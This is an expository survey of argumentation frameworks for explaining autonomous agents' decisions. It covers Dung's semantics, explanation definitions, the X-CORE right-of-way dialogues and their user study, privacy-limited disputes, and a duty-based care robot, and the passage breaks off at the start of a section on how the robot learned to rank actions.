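# Argumentation frameworks for explaining the decisions of autonomous agents

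## Arguments, attacks and explanations: the basics

An argumentation framework is a formal structure for working with conflicting reasons. It consists of a set of arguments and the attacks between them, usually drawn as a directed graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. Phan Minh Dung introduced the abstract form in 1995, and much of computational argumentation builds on it. One use of these frameworks is to explain the decisions of autonomous agents, which are robots, vehicles and programs that choose their actions without a person approving each one. The agent has a set of possible arguments for and against what it might do. It determines which are currently true, works out which of those survive attack, and reports the surviving arguments that bear on its decision.

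Suppose a delivery robot enters a lift, and somebody in the corridor asks why. Its makers could answer by printing its rules, which tell it not to enter a crowded lift, but to ignore the crowd if the people are getting out. Because these rules are general, the person would still have to guess which of them mattered in this case. In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) make a similar observation about regulations, noting that a ruleset has to cover many situations that have not arisen yet, so an agent that appeals to it must first establish which parts apply to the current situation.

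A log has the opposite defect. It would accurately list the door state, passenger count, battery level, motor command and a few hundred other entries from the right second, but it would not show that the passenger count was a reason for the decision and the battery level was irrelevant.

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, take an explanation to be a justification, so a belief that contributes nothing to the justification does not belong in the explanation. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, start from the counterfactual idea that an explanation points to a cause without which the outcome would not have occurred. The two approaches give the same explanation for a simple decision, but different ones when an agent has more good reasons than it needs.

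### Dung's framework

Formally, an abstract argumentation framework is a pair ⟨Args, Att⟩. Args is a set of arguments, and Att ⊆ Args × Args is the attack relation, so that (*x*, *y*) ∈ Att means that *x* attacks *y*. The framework is abstract because the content of an argument plays no part in the calculation. The lift needs only three:

- *a*: the robot may enter the lift
- *b*: the lift is crowded
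- *c*: the people are getting out

Here *b* attacks *a* and *c* attacks *b*, so Att = {(*b*, *a*), (*c*, *b*)}. Each argument has a verifier, a procedure that reads a sensor, a stored fact or a classifier's output and returns true or false. An argument is active at a given moment if its verifier returns true. The graph at that moment contains only the active arguments and the attacks between them.

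Dung's definitions then pick out the sets of arguments that a reasoner can hold together. A set S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. It defends an argument *x* if its members attack every attacker of *x*. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. With all three lift arguments active, the admissible sets are the empty set, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*}. The set {*a*} is not admissible because it does not attack *b*, which attacks *a*. Similarly, {*b*} is not admissible because it does not attack *c*, which attacks *b*.

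An admissible set that contains every argument it defends is a complete extension, and the smallest complete extension is the grounded extension. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension. We can find it by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever they attack, then accepting any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeating until nothing changes. In the lift example, nothing attacks *c*, so we accept it and reject *b*. That leaves *a* with no remaining attacker, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *c*} and the robot may enter.

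This behaviour differs from classical logic, where a new premise never removes an old conclusion. With *a* alone, the robot would enter. Adding *b* forces it to withdraw that conclusion, and adding *c* restores it. Raymond and colleagues give this as a reason for using argumentation, since people also draw conclusions from incomplete information and take them back when they learn more.

The grounded extension is the cautious choice. Other rules allow several extensions, so the reasoner needs a policy for handling them. Suppose *c* is inactive and two sensors disagree. A camera yields *b*, while a scale in the floor yields *d*, "the lift is nearly empty". Now *b* and *d* attack each other, and *b* still attacks *a*. The preferred extensions, which are the complete extensions not contained in any larger one, are {*b*} and {*a*, *d*}. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to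 at least one extension, so the robot accepts *a* and enters. A sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to every extension, so the robot waits. The grounded extension is empty here, which also means waiting. Because there is only ever one grounded extension, the two policies always agree on it. The cautious reading seems the natural default for a machine that moves among people.

*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes about ten kinds of argumentation framework used for explanation. Two extensions of Dung's abstract framework come up repeatedly in work on agents. Structured frameworks, such as assumption-based argumentation, represent what is inside each argument. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a deduction from assumptions by rules, and it attacks another argument by contradicting one of that argument's assumptions. For example, *b*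 might assume that the people inside will stay there, which *c* contradicts. Bipolar frameworks record support as well as attack, so "the attendant is waving the robot in" can count directly in favour of *a*.

### From an accepted argument to an explanation

Dung's definitions specify which sets of arguments are good, but the person in the corridor wants to know why one particular argument is good. As Fan and Toni remark, "because it belongs to a good set" is not a relevant explanation. A good set can contain any number of unrelated arguments. For example, if the robot also holds the argument "the parcel is blue", which attacks no argument and is attacked by none, the grounded extension contains it along with *a* and *c*.

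Their remedy is to require every member of the set to help defend the argument under discussion. In their definition, an argument *x* defends an argument *y* if *x* is *y*, if *x* attacks an attacker of *y*, or if a chain of such defences leads from *x* to *y*. A set is related admissible if it is admissible and contains an argument, called the topic, that all its members defend. An explanation of *a* is a related admissible set with *a* as its topic.

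With all three lift arguments active, the explanation of *a* is {*a*, *c*}, meaning that the robot entered because the people crowding the lift were getting out. The explanation leaves out the argument about the blue parcel because that argument defends only itself.

Now suppose *c* is inactive because the lift is crowded and everyone is staying put. The graph shrinks to *b* attacking *a*, the grounded extension is {*b*}, and the robot waits. Fan and Toni's definition gives no explanation here, because *a* belongs to no admissible set. Borg and Bex explain a rejected argument by collecting the direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not defend it against, which here gives {*b*}. They also prove that such an explanation is never empty under the grounded, complete and preferred rules, so the robot can always give a reason for not acting.

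In the third case, *b* is inactive while *c* stays active, as when two people step out of an otherwise empty lift. There are no attacks, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}, as it was when the lift was crowded and emptying, but the explanation of *a* is now just {*a*}. The robot still accepts *c*, which is still true, but leaves it out of the explanation because *a* has no attacker for *c* to counter.

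| Active arguments | Grounded extension | What the robot does | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*, *c*} | enters | {*a*, *c*} |
| *a*, *b* | {*b*} | waits | {*b*}, the unanswered objection |
| *a*, *c* | {*a*, *c*} | enters | {*a*} |

Borg and Bex leave the topic out of their basic explanations, so they would write {*c*} where Fan and Toni write {*a*, *c*}, and the empty set where Fan and Toni write {*a*}. They prove that the explanation of an accepted argument is empty exactly when nothing attacks that argument, and they advise application developers to prepare a separate message for that case, such as "There was no conflict, so no defence was needed."

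An agent therefore needs to check that its arguments are true and, separately, select the relevant ones. It checks each argument individually against the world, but uses the graph and the question to decide which are relevant. For example, *c* passes the same sensor check whether or not the lift is crowded, but is worth mentioning only when *b* is present. An agent that only checked for truth would again produce something like the log, while one that only selected for relevance could give a relevant but false reason, such as "the people were getting out" when nobody had moved.

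The same graph can also answer a contrastive question. Somebody who asks why the robot entered *rather than waited* wants to know why the argument for waiting, *b* in the lift example, failed. Argument *c* answers both halves of the question because it defends *a* by defeating *b*. Borg and Bex prove a more general version of this overlap, relating the defenders of an accepted argument to the reasons for rejecting its attackers. Argumentation researchers were late to study contrastive explanation as a topic in its own right. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) reported extensive work on contrastive explanations for the decisions of learning systems, but no earlier results for conclusions reached by argumentation.

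### Finding the explanation

Fan and Toni compute explanations with dispute trees, which represent a dispute between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts forward the topic at the root. Below each proponent argument, the tree lists every attack on it as an opponent move, and below each opponent argument it places at most one reply. If every opponent move gets a reply and no argument appears on both sides, the proponent's arguments together form an explanation. In the crowded lift example, the tree is a single line in which the proponent claims that the robot may enter (*a*), the opponent objects that the lift is crowded, and the proponent replies that the people are getting out (*c*). The explanation therefore consists of *a* and *c*. The tree can be read as a short dialogue, and Čyras and colleagues note that conversational explanations are a popular way of presenting this material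 to users.

Borg and Bex count the attacks on the path from an argument to the topic. The argument defends the topic if the number is even and attacks it if the number is odd. So *c*, two attacks away from *a*, defends it, and *b*, one attack away, attacks it. Once the agent has the extensions, collecting these paths takes polynomial time, proportional to the number of arguments times the square of the number of attacks.

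In a graph with loops or several routes, one argument can reach the topic by paths of both odd and even length, so it both attacks and defends the topic. Borg and Bex construct a framework in which the same argument helps to explain why the topic is in one preferred extension and why it is missing from another. This is not a formal problem, but designers who want explanations that people can follow have some reason to keep the graph simple.

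### When there are more reasons than needed

The robot could have one more argument, *e*, "the passenger count is ten minutes old", which attacks *b* as *c* does. With all the arguments active, *a* would then have three explanations, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *e*} and {*a*, *c*, *e*}, and the robot would have to choose which to give.

Fan and Toni compare the size of explanations in two ways, by number of members and by set inclusion. A minimal explanation has the fewest members. A compact explanation contains no smaller explanation, so removing any member would leave some objection unanswered. A maximal explanation has the most members, and a verbose explanation is not contained in any larger one. In the lift example, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *e*} are both minimal and compact, and {*a*, *c*, *e*} is both maximal and verbose.

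The two measures give different results in Fan and Toni's example, where an agent must choose between a student hall, the John Howard Hotel and the Ritz. There are two objections to choosing the hall, one in favour of each hotel. The agent can answer both with the single argument that neither hotel is cheap, or it can answer them separately by arguing that the John Howard is not quiet and that the Ritz has no free rooms. Both explanations are compact, since no argument can be removed from either, but only the one about price is minimal, because it uses fewer arguments. The argument that London has good public transport is also true, but it appears in no explanation of the choice.

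Borg and Bex add two tests from research on how people choose among explanations. A set of arguments is sufficient for accepting *a* if it is conflict-free, is relevant to *a*, and defends both *a* and its own members against every attacker. An argument is necessary if it defends *a* and no admissible set contains *a* without it. In the original lift example, *c* is both sufficient and necessary. Once *e* is added, *c* and *e* are each sufficient, but neither is necessary because either can defend *a* without the other. The necessary arguments are always those that all the sufficient sets share, and here the sets share only *a*.

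The counterfactual idea of explanation runs into difficulty here because the robot still enters if either *c* or *e* is removed. On a strict reading, neither is the cause, so a robot that reported only necessary arguments would have nothing to add to *a*, even though its case is strongest in this situation. Sufficiency avoids that problem, but a minimal sufficient answer can mislead. If the robot mentions only *c*, and the listener later learns that the door sensor was faulty and nobody was getting out, the listener will conclude that the robot should have waited, because it never mentioned its second reason. Which answer is better depends on whether the person wants a quick reply in a corridor or is investigating an accident.

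When arguments are structured, a premise can sometimes be necessary even though no single argument is. Suppose *c* and *e* both depend on the same door camera, which records people leaving and also timestamps the passenger count. Neither argument is necessary, but the camera is, and "everything here depended on the door camera" may be the most useful sentence in the explanation. Borg and Bex's definitions capture this by first breaking the arguments into premises or rules and then looking for what the sufficient sets have in common. Looking for common arguments first would miss the shared premise. They illustrate the approach on an argumentation system in use at the Netherlands Police, where the tests for necessity and sufficiency help to reduce an explanation to its core reasons.

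Determining whether any of these sets serves people better requires empirical evidence as well as definitions. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) reviewed systems that combine the two fields and called the lack of user studies supporting the presumed benefits of argumentation a crucial gap.

### Intrinsic and post hoc explanation

Everything so far assumes that the robot entered the lift *because* *a* was in the grounded extension. But an argument graph can also explain a decision that was made some other way. Čyras and colleagues call an explanation intrinsic when the system itself decides by argumentation, and post hoc when the graph is derived from a system that does not. They further divide post hoc explanations by how much of the original system the graph captures.

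A complete post hoc explanation relies on an exact mapping between the system and an argumentation framework. In one scheduling method that Čyras and colleagues describe, each argument stands for assigning a job to a machine, the attacks encode the constraints, and a bad schedule corresponds to a set of arguments in which one attacks another. The user can see from that attack what to repair, for instance which two jobs to swap. An approximate explanation captures only part of the system. Čyras and colleagues place several recommender systems in this category, along with work on neural networks and Bayesian networks, but they warn that the boundaries between all these types of explanation are not sharp.

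The difference matters because two robots can give the same explanation after deciding in different ways. One robot computes the grounded extension and enters because of it. In another, a trained neural network outputs "enter", and a separate module then builds a graph and finds {*a*, *c*}. Both tell the person in the corridor that the people were getting out. This explanation reports what determined the first robot's decision, but it is a hypothesis about the second, whose network may have responded to the colour of the lift doors. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision, and an approximate mapping does not establish how faithful the explanation is.

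Intrinsic explanation also has limits. It accurately shows how the conflicts between arguments were resolved, but the verifier that declared *c* true may itself be a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. The explanation also cannot include an objection that the designers never put in the graph, such as the robot's weight exceeding the lift's remaining capacity.

Agents that use argumentation to explain their decisions differ in their sensors, their argument graphs and how much they rely on a trained model, but they follow the same three steps. First, they check which arguments hold in the current situation. Next, they resolve conflicts among those arguments by computing an extension, playing out a dialogue or applying some other rule. Finally, they select from the remaining arguments those that answer the question asked.

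## Right-of-way disputes: agents that verify each argument before using it

The lift robot had only its own reasons to consider. When two agents want the same stretch of road, each has reasons to go first, and they have to settle who gives way before they meet. Raymond and colleagues proposed an architecture for such disputes in 2019, called X-CORE (explainable conflict resolution). They presented a version with tidier definitions and the same results in May 2020 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

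In one example, a vehicle crosses a road junction on green and nearly hits another that has run a red light. Most highway codes forbid crossing the stop line on red but exempt emergency vehicles, so right of way depends on whether the second vehicle is one. If it is an ambulance, its driver can cite the exemption. Otherwise, the driver has no argument against the ban. X-CORE turns a written ruleset into arguments, attacks and checks, so that software agents can settle the dispute in the same way and then explain the result.

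### Culture and verifiers

Raymond and colleagues call the shared ruleset a culture. It is an argumentation framework with one addition, a set of propositions. A proposition is an argument, such as "I should have right of way", that a player can open with to ask for a disputed resource. Every culture has at least one proposition, and all the agents in a system must have the same culture.

The direction of the attacks encodes priority. Suppose a culture contains the arguments "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire engine", both of which attack another vehicle's claim to right of way. If the ambulance argument also attacks the fire engine argument, ambulances go first. Reversing that attack produces a different culture, in which fire engines go first.

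In X-CORE, a verifier takes both the player and the context as inputs, because "I am an ambulance" can be true for one vehicle and false for the other at the same moment. The verifier of a proposition always returns true, because a proposition is a request and there is no fact to check.

Formally, a verifier can be any computation that finishes. If it returns true, the argument agrees with what the agent believes, so an agent with mistaken beliefs can verify a false argument.

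To build a system, the designer therefore writes an argument and a verifier for each rule, then specifies which arguments attack which others. Raymond and colleagues suggest that this could be easier than writing one large program to reproduce a complicated ruleset, since a designer can change the agents' behaviour by adding or removing an argument or changing an attack.

### A dispute under two rules

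Their worked example has two rules. An agent should have right of way if its rank is higher than the other agent's. It should also have right of way if it is tasked (on an assigned job) and the other agent is not, whatever their ranks. The culture has three arguments:

- *p*: I should have right of way
- *r*: my rank is higher than yours
- *t*: I am tasked and you are not

The arguments *r* and *t* both attack *p*, and *t* attacks *r* because the second rule overrides the first. Agent 1 has rank 2 and is tasked. Agent 2 has rank 4 and is not. The verifiers give these results:

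| Argument | Agent 1 as speaker | Agent 2 as speaker |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | true | true |
| *r* | false, since 2 is less than 4 | true, since 4 is greater than 2 |
| *t* | true | false |

The agents then play a dialogue game. The proponent opens with a proposition and the players take turns. Each later move must attack the previous one, and a player can only use arguments that its own verifiers return as true. Nobody may repeat a move, play an argument that attacks itself, or play one that an earlier move attacks. A player with no move left loses.

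Suppose agent 1 opens with *p*. Agent 2 has one true argument that attacks *p*, so it plays *r*, citing its higher rank. Agent 1 replies with *t*. The culture contains no attack on *t*, so agent 1 wins and keeps to its course while agent 2 finds another route.

If agent 2 opens instead, agent 1 answers *p* with *t* and wins after two moves. The order does matter when two agents have equal rank and are both tasked, a tie the written rules do not cover. Neither agent can then verify *r* or *t*, so whichever asks first gets the right of way.

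Without verifiers, nothing in the same graph attacks *t*, so we accept it and reject both *r* and *p*. The grounded extension is {*t*}, as is the only preferred extension. We therefore reject the proposition for every pair of agents, whether agent 1 or agent 2 asks, even if the one asking is a tasked general who has met an idle private.

Removing false arguments from the graph would not fix this on its own. In the example, *r* is true for agent 2 and *t* is true for agent 1, so all three arguments are active and the grounded extension is still {*t*}. The dialogue reaches the right answer because it also tracks which agent makes each argument. Agent 1 uses *t* to defend its own claim, although *t* attacks that claim in the culture's graph. Agent 1's two moves, *p* and *t*, are therefore not a conflict-free set in that graph, so they would not count as an explanation under Fan and Toni's definition.

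Giving each player a separate copy of every argument, and allowing attacks only between opponents, fixes this. Agent 1's copy of *t* then attacks agent 2's copy of *r* but not agent 1's copy of *p*. When agent 1 asks, the grounded extension contains agent 1's copies of *p* and *t*, which together are an explanation of *p* in Fan and Toni's sense. Raymond and colleagues introduced such a split in their next paper, for a related reason.

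### Choosing an explanation from the history

In X-CORE, an explanation is any selection of the players' moves that includes the final, winning move. A plain explanation contains only the winner's moves, while a contrastive one includes at least one of the loser's. An *n*-reason explanation has exactly *n* moves, so a designer can limit its length.

When agent 1 opens, the history is *p*, *r*, *t*. The plain explanations are {*t*} and {*p*, *t*}, and the contrastive ones are {*r*, *t*} and {*p*, *r*, *t*}. {*r*, *t*} is the only contrastive explanation with two moves. In words, agent 1 has right of way because it is tasked and agent 2 is not, even though agent 2 has the higher rank.

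When agent 2 opens, neither agent mentions rank. The history has only two moves, and the two-reason contrastive explanation is that agent 2 asked for right of way but agent 1 is tasked and agent 2 is not. This explanation is correct, but it does not help someone wondering why the higher-ranked agent lost, because an explanation drawn from a history can only include objections that a player raised.

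Raymond and colleagues call these explanations post hoc because the agents choose their moves freely and X-CORE selects the explanation afterwards. Under the definition Čyras and colleagues use, the explanations are closer to intrinsic, since the outcome of the dialogue determines which software agent gives way. The post hoc label fits human players better, because they can ignore that outcome and drive on.

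### The Busy Barracks study

To test whether the explanations help people, Raymond and colleagues built a computer game called Busy Barracks. The participant steers a military official across a grid that eight software agents are also crossing, and everyone moves at the same time. The participant starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one for every move or wait, five for every collision and one for every ten seconds that pass. The score is the fuel left at the end.

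The participant has the ruleset on paper and can see each opponent's properties and planned path. Software agents with right of way keep to their course and the others reroute, so the participant has to work out which agents will give way. A mistake leads to a collision or to both sides giving way needlessly. In every version, four of the eight agents have right of way over the participant.

The study used three versions of the rules. The easy version was the two-rule culture above, the medium one had four properties and four rules, and the hard one had six properties and nine rules. The researchers recruited 35 students and staff from the university and assigned 11 to the easy version and 12 to each of the others. Each person played one round with hints and one without, and the researchers alternated which came first. Each hint was a two-reason contrastive explanation, taken from a dialogue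 that X-CORE ran in the background between the participant's character and the opponent.

For each person, the researchers calculated the change from the round without hints to the round with them, then compared these changes across the three versions. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether any group differed from the others, then one-sided Mann–Whitney tests on pairs of groups, predicting that hints would help more in the harder version.

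| Change with hints | All three groups | Easy and hard | Medium and hard | Easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | H = 11.63, p = 0.003 | U = 11.5, p = 0.0004 | U = 34.0, p = 0.015 | U = 48.5, p = 0.147 |
| Collisions | H = 9.83, p = 0.007 | U = 111.5, p = 0.002 | U = 112.5, p = 0.008 | U = 72.5, p = 0.346 |
| Time | H = 3.61, p = 0.16 | U = 94.0, p = 0.04 | not reported | not reported |

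The U values can be read as counts of pairs. Pairing each of the 11 easy players with each of the 12 hard players gives 132 pairs, and the easy player's score improved more in only 11.5 of them, counting a tie as half. That is a large difference, and the result for collisions is in the same direction. The result for time is much weaker, as the test across all three groups found no significant difference.

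The easy players scored better without hints (U = 88.0, p = 0.03), while the hard players scored better with them (U = 36.0, p = 0.019). In interviews, six of the 11 easy players said the hints were not useful. Five of the 12 medium players used them to check their own reasoning, while four found no use for them. Nine of the 12 hard players called the hints very useful and mainly relied on them. In the questionnaires, hints also reduced the sense of challenge more for hard players than for easy ones (p = 0.001).

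A stricter, two-sided test would roughly double each p-value. The difference between easy and hard would remain clear for score (about 0.0008) and collisions (about 0.004), but the p-value for time would rise to about 0.08. The three measures also overlap, since collisions and slow play both use up fuel and so lower the score. Raymond and colleagues report more than two dozen tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

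The evidence that hints hurt players with simple rules is weaker. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and the study had predicted a smaller benefit for simple rules, not a loss. The test also treats the two rounds as if different people had played them, although the same 11 people played both. A hint about two simple rules could plausibly waste time, but this result is better read as a reason to run another experiment.

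A bigger problem is that the hints gave players the answer along with the reason. Anybody who read "you have right of way because you are tasked" could ignore the reason and drive on. Raymond and colleagues point out that participants had all the information they needed in both rounds, so the hints added no new facts. But the hints did give players the result of applying up to nine rules, and applying them under time pressure was the hard part of the game. A third round that showed only "give way" or "keep going" would have separated the value of the answer from the value of the explanation. The study gives good evidence that people play better under complicated rules when software applies the rules for them, but much less evidence that the reasons helped.

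The study also did not compare the hints with another method of explanation. An ordinary program with nine conditional statements could have printed the same hints, and the participants would presumably have done just as well. Nobody saw a wrong hint, because the dialogue that produced the hints also decided how the agents moved. The study therefore could not show whether the stated reason helps a person notice a mistake, which would be useful to know for the hard players, who mostly relied on the hints.

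### When agents withhold facts

X-CORE assumes that each agent knows everything relevant about the other, and that a dispute continues until one side runs out of arguments. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) drops both assumptions. Its example is a dispute between two passengers, Belle and Cadence, over a priority seat. Both accept that the older person should have it, unless the younger has a more serious health condition. Neither knows the other's age or health, so neither can verify a comparison unless the other discloses some information.

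They therefore split each argument into a hypothesis and a verified fact. To raise a hypothesis, a player has to disclose its own side of the comparison. When Cadence asks for the seat, Belle can reply that she may be older than Cadence and reveal that she is 60. Cadence can then check the claim privately. If Cadence is older, Cadence can either reveal that age and refute Belle, or keep it private and raise the question of health. Each player also has a separate copy of every hypothesis and fact, as the two-rule example required.

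Each disclosure uses up part of a player's fixed privacy budget, so a player can lose in two ways. It may run out of arguments, in which case it has no ground for objecting to the result. Or it may still have an argument but too little budget left to disclose it, in which case it concedes without being convinced.

Raymond and colleagues define fairness by comparing three outcomes of a dispute:

- the actual outcome, given what the two agents disclosed
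- the objectively fair outcome, which the shared rules would give if both agents knew everything
- the subjectively fair outcome for one agent, given everything about itself and whatever the other disclosed

Objective fairness loss is 0 if the actual outcome matches the objectively fair one and 1 if it does not. An agent's subjective fairness loss is calculated the same way, but against the outcome that is fair from its point of view.

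Suppose Cadence is 45 and has a health condition but cannot reveal it. Belle reveals her age, Cadence concedes, and Belle gets the seat. If Cadence's condition is more serious than Belle's, the outcome is both objectively and subjectively unfair. If Belle's condition is more serious, Belle should have the seat and the objective loss is 0. But Cadence does not know about Belle's health and still has an unanswered objection, so the subjective loss is 1.

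The history is the same in both cases, so any explanation drawn from it will also be the same, namely that Belle gets the seat because of her age. Each argument in it has passed its check, but the explanation omits that the dispute ended because Cadence's privacy budget had run out. Adding a losing move would not help, because Cadence never made the move that mattered. A faithful explanation would need to record why the loser stopped as well as what the players said.

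Raymond and colleagues prove that both kinds of loss are zero when the agents disclose everything, provided that the procedure gives the fair result under full information and each agent accepts that result once it has the information. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so they used simulations to test smaller disclosure budgets.

They generated 1,900 random cultures, each with 50 arguments, about 400 attacks and 50 agents. Disclosures cost between 1 and 20 units, and budgets ranged from 0 to 59. The agents chose their moves by one of four strategies:

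- random, which picks any available argument
- minimum cost, which picks the cheapest
- offensive, which picks the argument that attacks the most others
- defensive, which picks the argument that the fewest others attack

With budgets near zero, all four strategies did badly because the agents could hardly disclose anything. With large budgets, subjective loss fell to zero for all of them. With budgets in between, the defensive strategy produced the least unfairness of both kinds. Raymond and colleagues had expected this, since an argument with few attackers is more likely to end the dispute. In another run of about 10 million dialogues with no budget limit, the defensive strategy also resolved disputes while giving up less privacy.

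Objective loss never reached zero, however large the budget. Raymond and colleagues attribute this mainly to their standard of fairness, under which a proponent wins only if every objection to its proposition fails. The speedboat rules from their second experiment can illustrate the problem. Under these rules, a police boat's category overrides the cost of the other boat but not its payload, and payload does not override category. If a cheap, empty police boat meets an expensive civilian boat carrying medical supplies, and the two are otherwise equal, each has an objection that the other cannot answer, so whichever boat is the proponent loses.

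A dialogue between the same two boats can end differently, even if they know everything about each other and play only true arguments. Suppose the police boat asks for right of way, the civilian boat objects that it is more expensive, and the police boat replies with its category. The civilian boat has no argument that attacks this reply, and it cannot go back and mention the medical supplies. It loses a dispute it would have won with a better first move. The choice of strategy therefore affects both who wins and how much the players disclose. Raymond and colleagues suggest letting agents backtrack in future work.

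In the speedboat simulation, 16 boats crossed a stretch of water 20 km long and 2 km wide, eight from each end, at up to 30 metres per second. Thirteen properties could decide right of way, including the boat's age and whether it carried a head of state. Privacy cost represented the time needed to get clearance to reveal information. It was zero for a boat's general category and 20 units for the fact that the boat was on an undercover operation.

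Two boats began a dispute when they came within 1,000 metres of each other. The loser started to turn away at a distance of

*r* = 1000 − (*z* / 2*g*) × (1000 − 100) metres,

where *z* is the total privacy cost that the two boats incurred and 2*g* is their combined budget, which was 60 in the main comparison. A dispute that cost 20 units left the loser 700 metres in which to turn, or about twelve seconds if the boats were approaching head-on at full speed. One that cost all 60 units left 100 metres, which is less than two seconds.

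To measure unfairness, the researchers compared the path that each boat took with two hypothetical paths. In the first, the boat had full information without using any of its budget. In the second, it refused to give way whenever it had lost a dispute only because of its budget. Objective unfairness was the distance from the actual path to the first hypothetical path, and subjective unfairness was the distance to the second. They called the distance between the two hypothetical paths the subjectivity gap. The 2021 preprint misprints the formula for this gap. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2022), the version published in a journal the following February, corrects it.

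The offensive and defensive strategies gave smoother rides and less unfairness than the other two, and almost eliminated subjective unfairness at this budget. The minimum-cost strategy came last, behind even random choice. In this ruleset the strong arguments tend to reveal more sensitive information, so a boat that always reveals its least sensitive fact gives up privacy in a series of disclosures that its opponent can override.

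These results depend on the generous assumptions that all the agents tell the truth, use the same strategy and have the same budget. The statistical tests count 1,600 boats for each strategy, but these came from 100 runs, and boats in the same run were not independent because one boat's turn could force several others off course. The experiments had no human participants. They calculate "subjective unfairness" as a mismatch between two outcomes, so they do not show how a person would react to losing because of something they preferred to keep private.

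### Later work on explanatory dialogues

Both papers became part of a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), which also uses explanations in training. It describes learning agents that use explanations to organise their past experience, and groups of agents that exchange explanations when each can see only part of its surroundings. The thesis concludes that designers should consider how agents use explanations as well as how they generate them.

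Rago, Li and Toni relax the assumption of a shared culture in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023). They give each agent a private bipolar framework with a starting strength for every argument. In one example, an agent gives the disputed claim a strength of 0.6, an argument against it 0.8 and an argument for it 0.2. Agents that disagree about a claim take turns contributing attacks and supports from their frameworks. They can know different arguments, but if two agents both know a pair of arguments, they must agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. The method would therefore still not cover two drivers who disagreed about whether being tasked overrides rank.

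*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) describes dialogues in which one agent explains a claim to another. It proves that every such dialogue ends and succeeds, meaning that the claim follows logically from the second agent's knowledge once that agent has added arguments the first presented. This guarantee is useful for software, but a person can hear a valid argument and remain unconvinced. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) records the exchange between two agents as a growing tree, which can hold several lines of dispute rather than the single line that an X-CORE dialogue follows.

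More recently, *ArgRE* (2026) applied argument graphs to agents that negotiate the requirements for a system. One of its cases concerns why the agents relaxed a 500-millisecond limit. A version without a graph merged the agents' proposals by priority and could not provide a structured explanation. With the graph, a reader can trace the decision from the original proposal, through one agent's objection about the budget and another's revisions, to the final design. The comparison is qualitative, so it shows that this record exists but not how much it helps readers.

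X-CORE's designers wrote each argument by hand, but newer systems can also use language models to extract arguments from text. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that any formal guarantee then depends on the extracted arguments being accurate and complete. The dispute over the seat shows why accuracy alone is not enough, since the argument about Belle's age was true but the one about Cadence's health was missing.

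## A care robot that justifies its actions by duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a care robot that they call a value-driven agent. It gets its priorities from ethicists' judgements about particular cases, whereas in X-CORE a designer decides by hand which reasons override which. The robot scores each action it could take against a list of duties, ranks the actions, and carries out the top-ranked one. In *Representation, justification, and explanation in a value-driven agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2020) translated that ranking into an argumentation framework so that the robot could explain its choices.

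Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a care robot making rounds in an assisted living facility. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and promises to take it later. The robot accepts this because respecting his decision matters more than a small benefit. Before the robot reminds him again, a doctor advises that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores the second reminder, so the robot tells a nurse.

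### Duties and the action matrix

The robot's scores start from ten perceptions, each either true or false. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list two about the battery (whether it is low and whether it is full) and three about medication (whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it and whether the patient has refused). The other five record whether the patient has stayed immobile for a long time, whether the robot has engaged with the patient, whether there has been a lack of interaction, whether the robot has given a warning and whether the patient ignored it. The robot has six actions to choose from. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage with the patient, warn a patient who refuses, notify an overseer or seek a task. It has seven duties:

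- to honour commitments
- to maintain its readiness for work
- to minimise harm to the patient
- to maximise good to the patient
- to minimise non-interaction
- to respect the patient's autonomy
- to prevent persistent immobility

These are prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind unless another duty overrides them. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) prefer them to theories based on a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, because they argue that such theories have exceptions. But a robot needs a general principle for deciding which duty takes priority when duties conflict, and Ross's followers did not offer one.

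For each action, the robot gives every duty a score from 2 (the action satisfies it much) through 0 (it neither satisfies nor violates it) to −2 (the action violates it much). Together, the six rows of scores form the action matrix. Liao and colleagues work through a situation with these scores:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
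| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction and immobility duties score 0 for every action here, so the table omits them. A positive score for harm means the action reduces harm. Warning the patient and notifying an overseer reduce harm equally, but notifying violates the patient's autonomy more.

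The matrix changes with the robot's perceptions. In another matrix, from Anderson and colleagues, reminding the patient fulfils the duty to honour commitments and every other action violates it, so the robot gives the reminder.

### How the robot learned to rank actions

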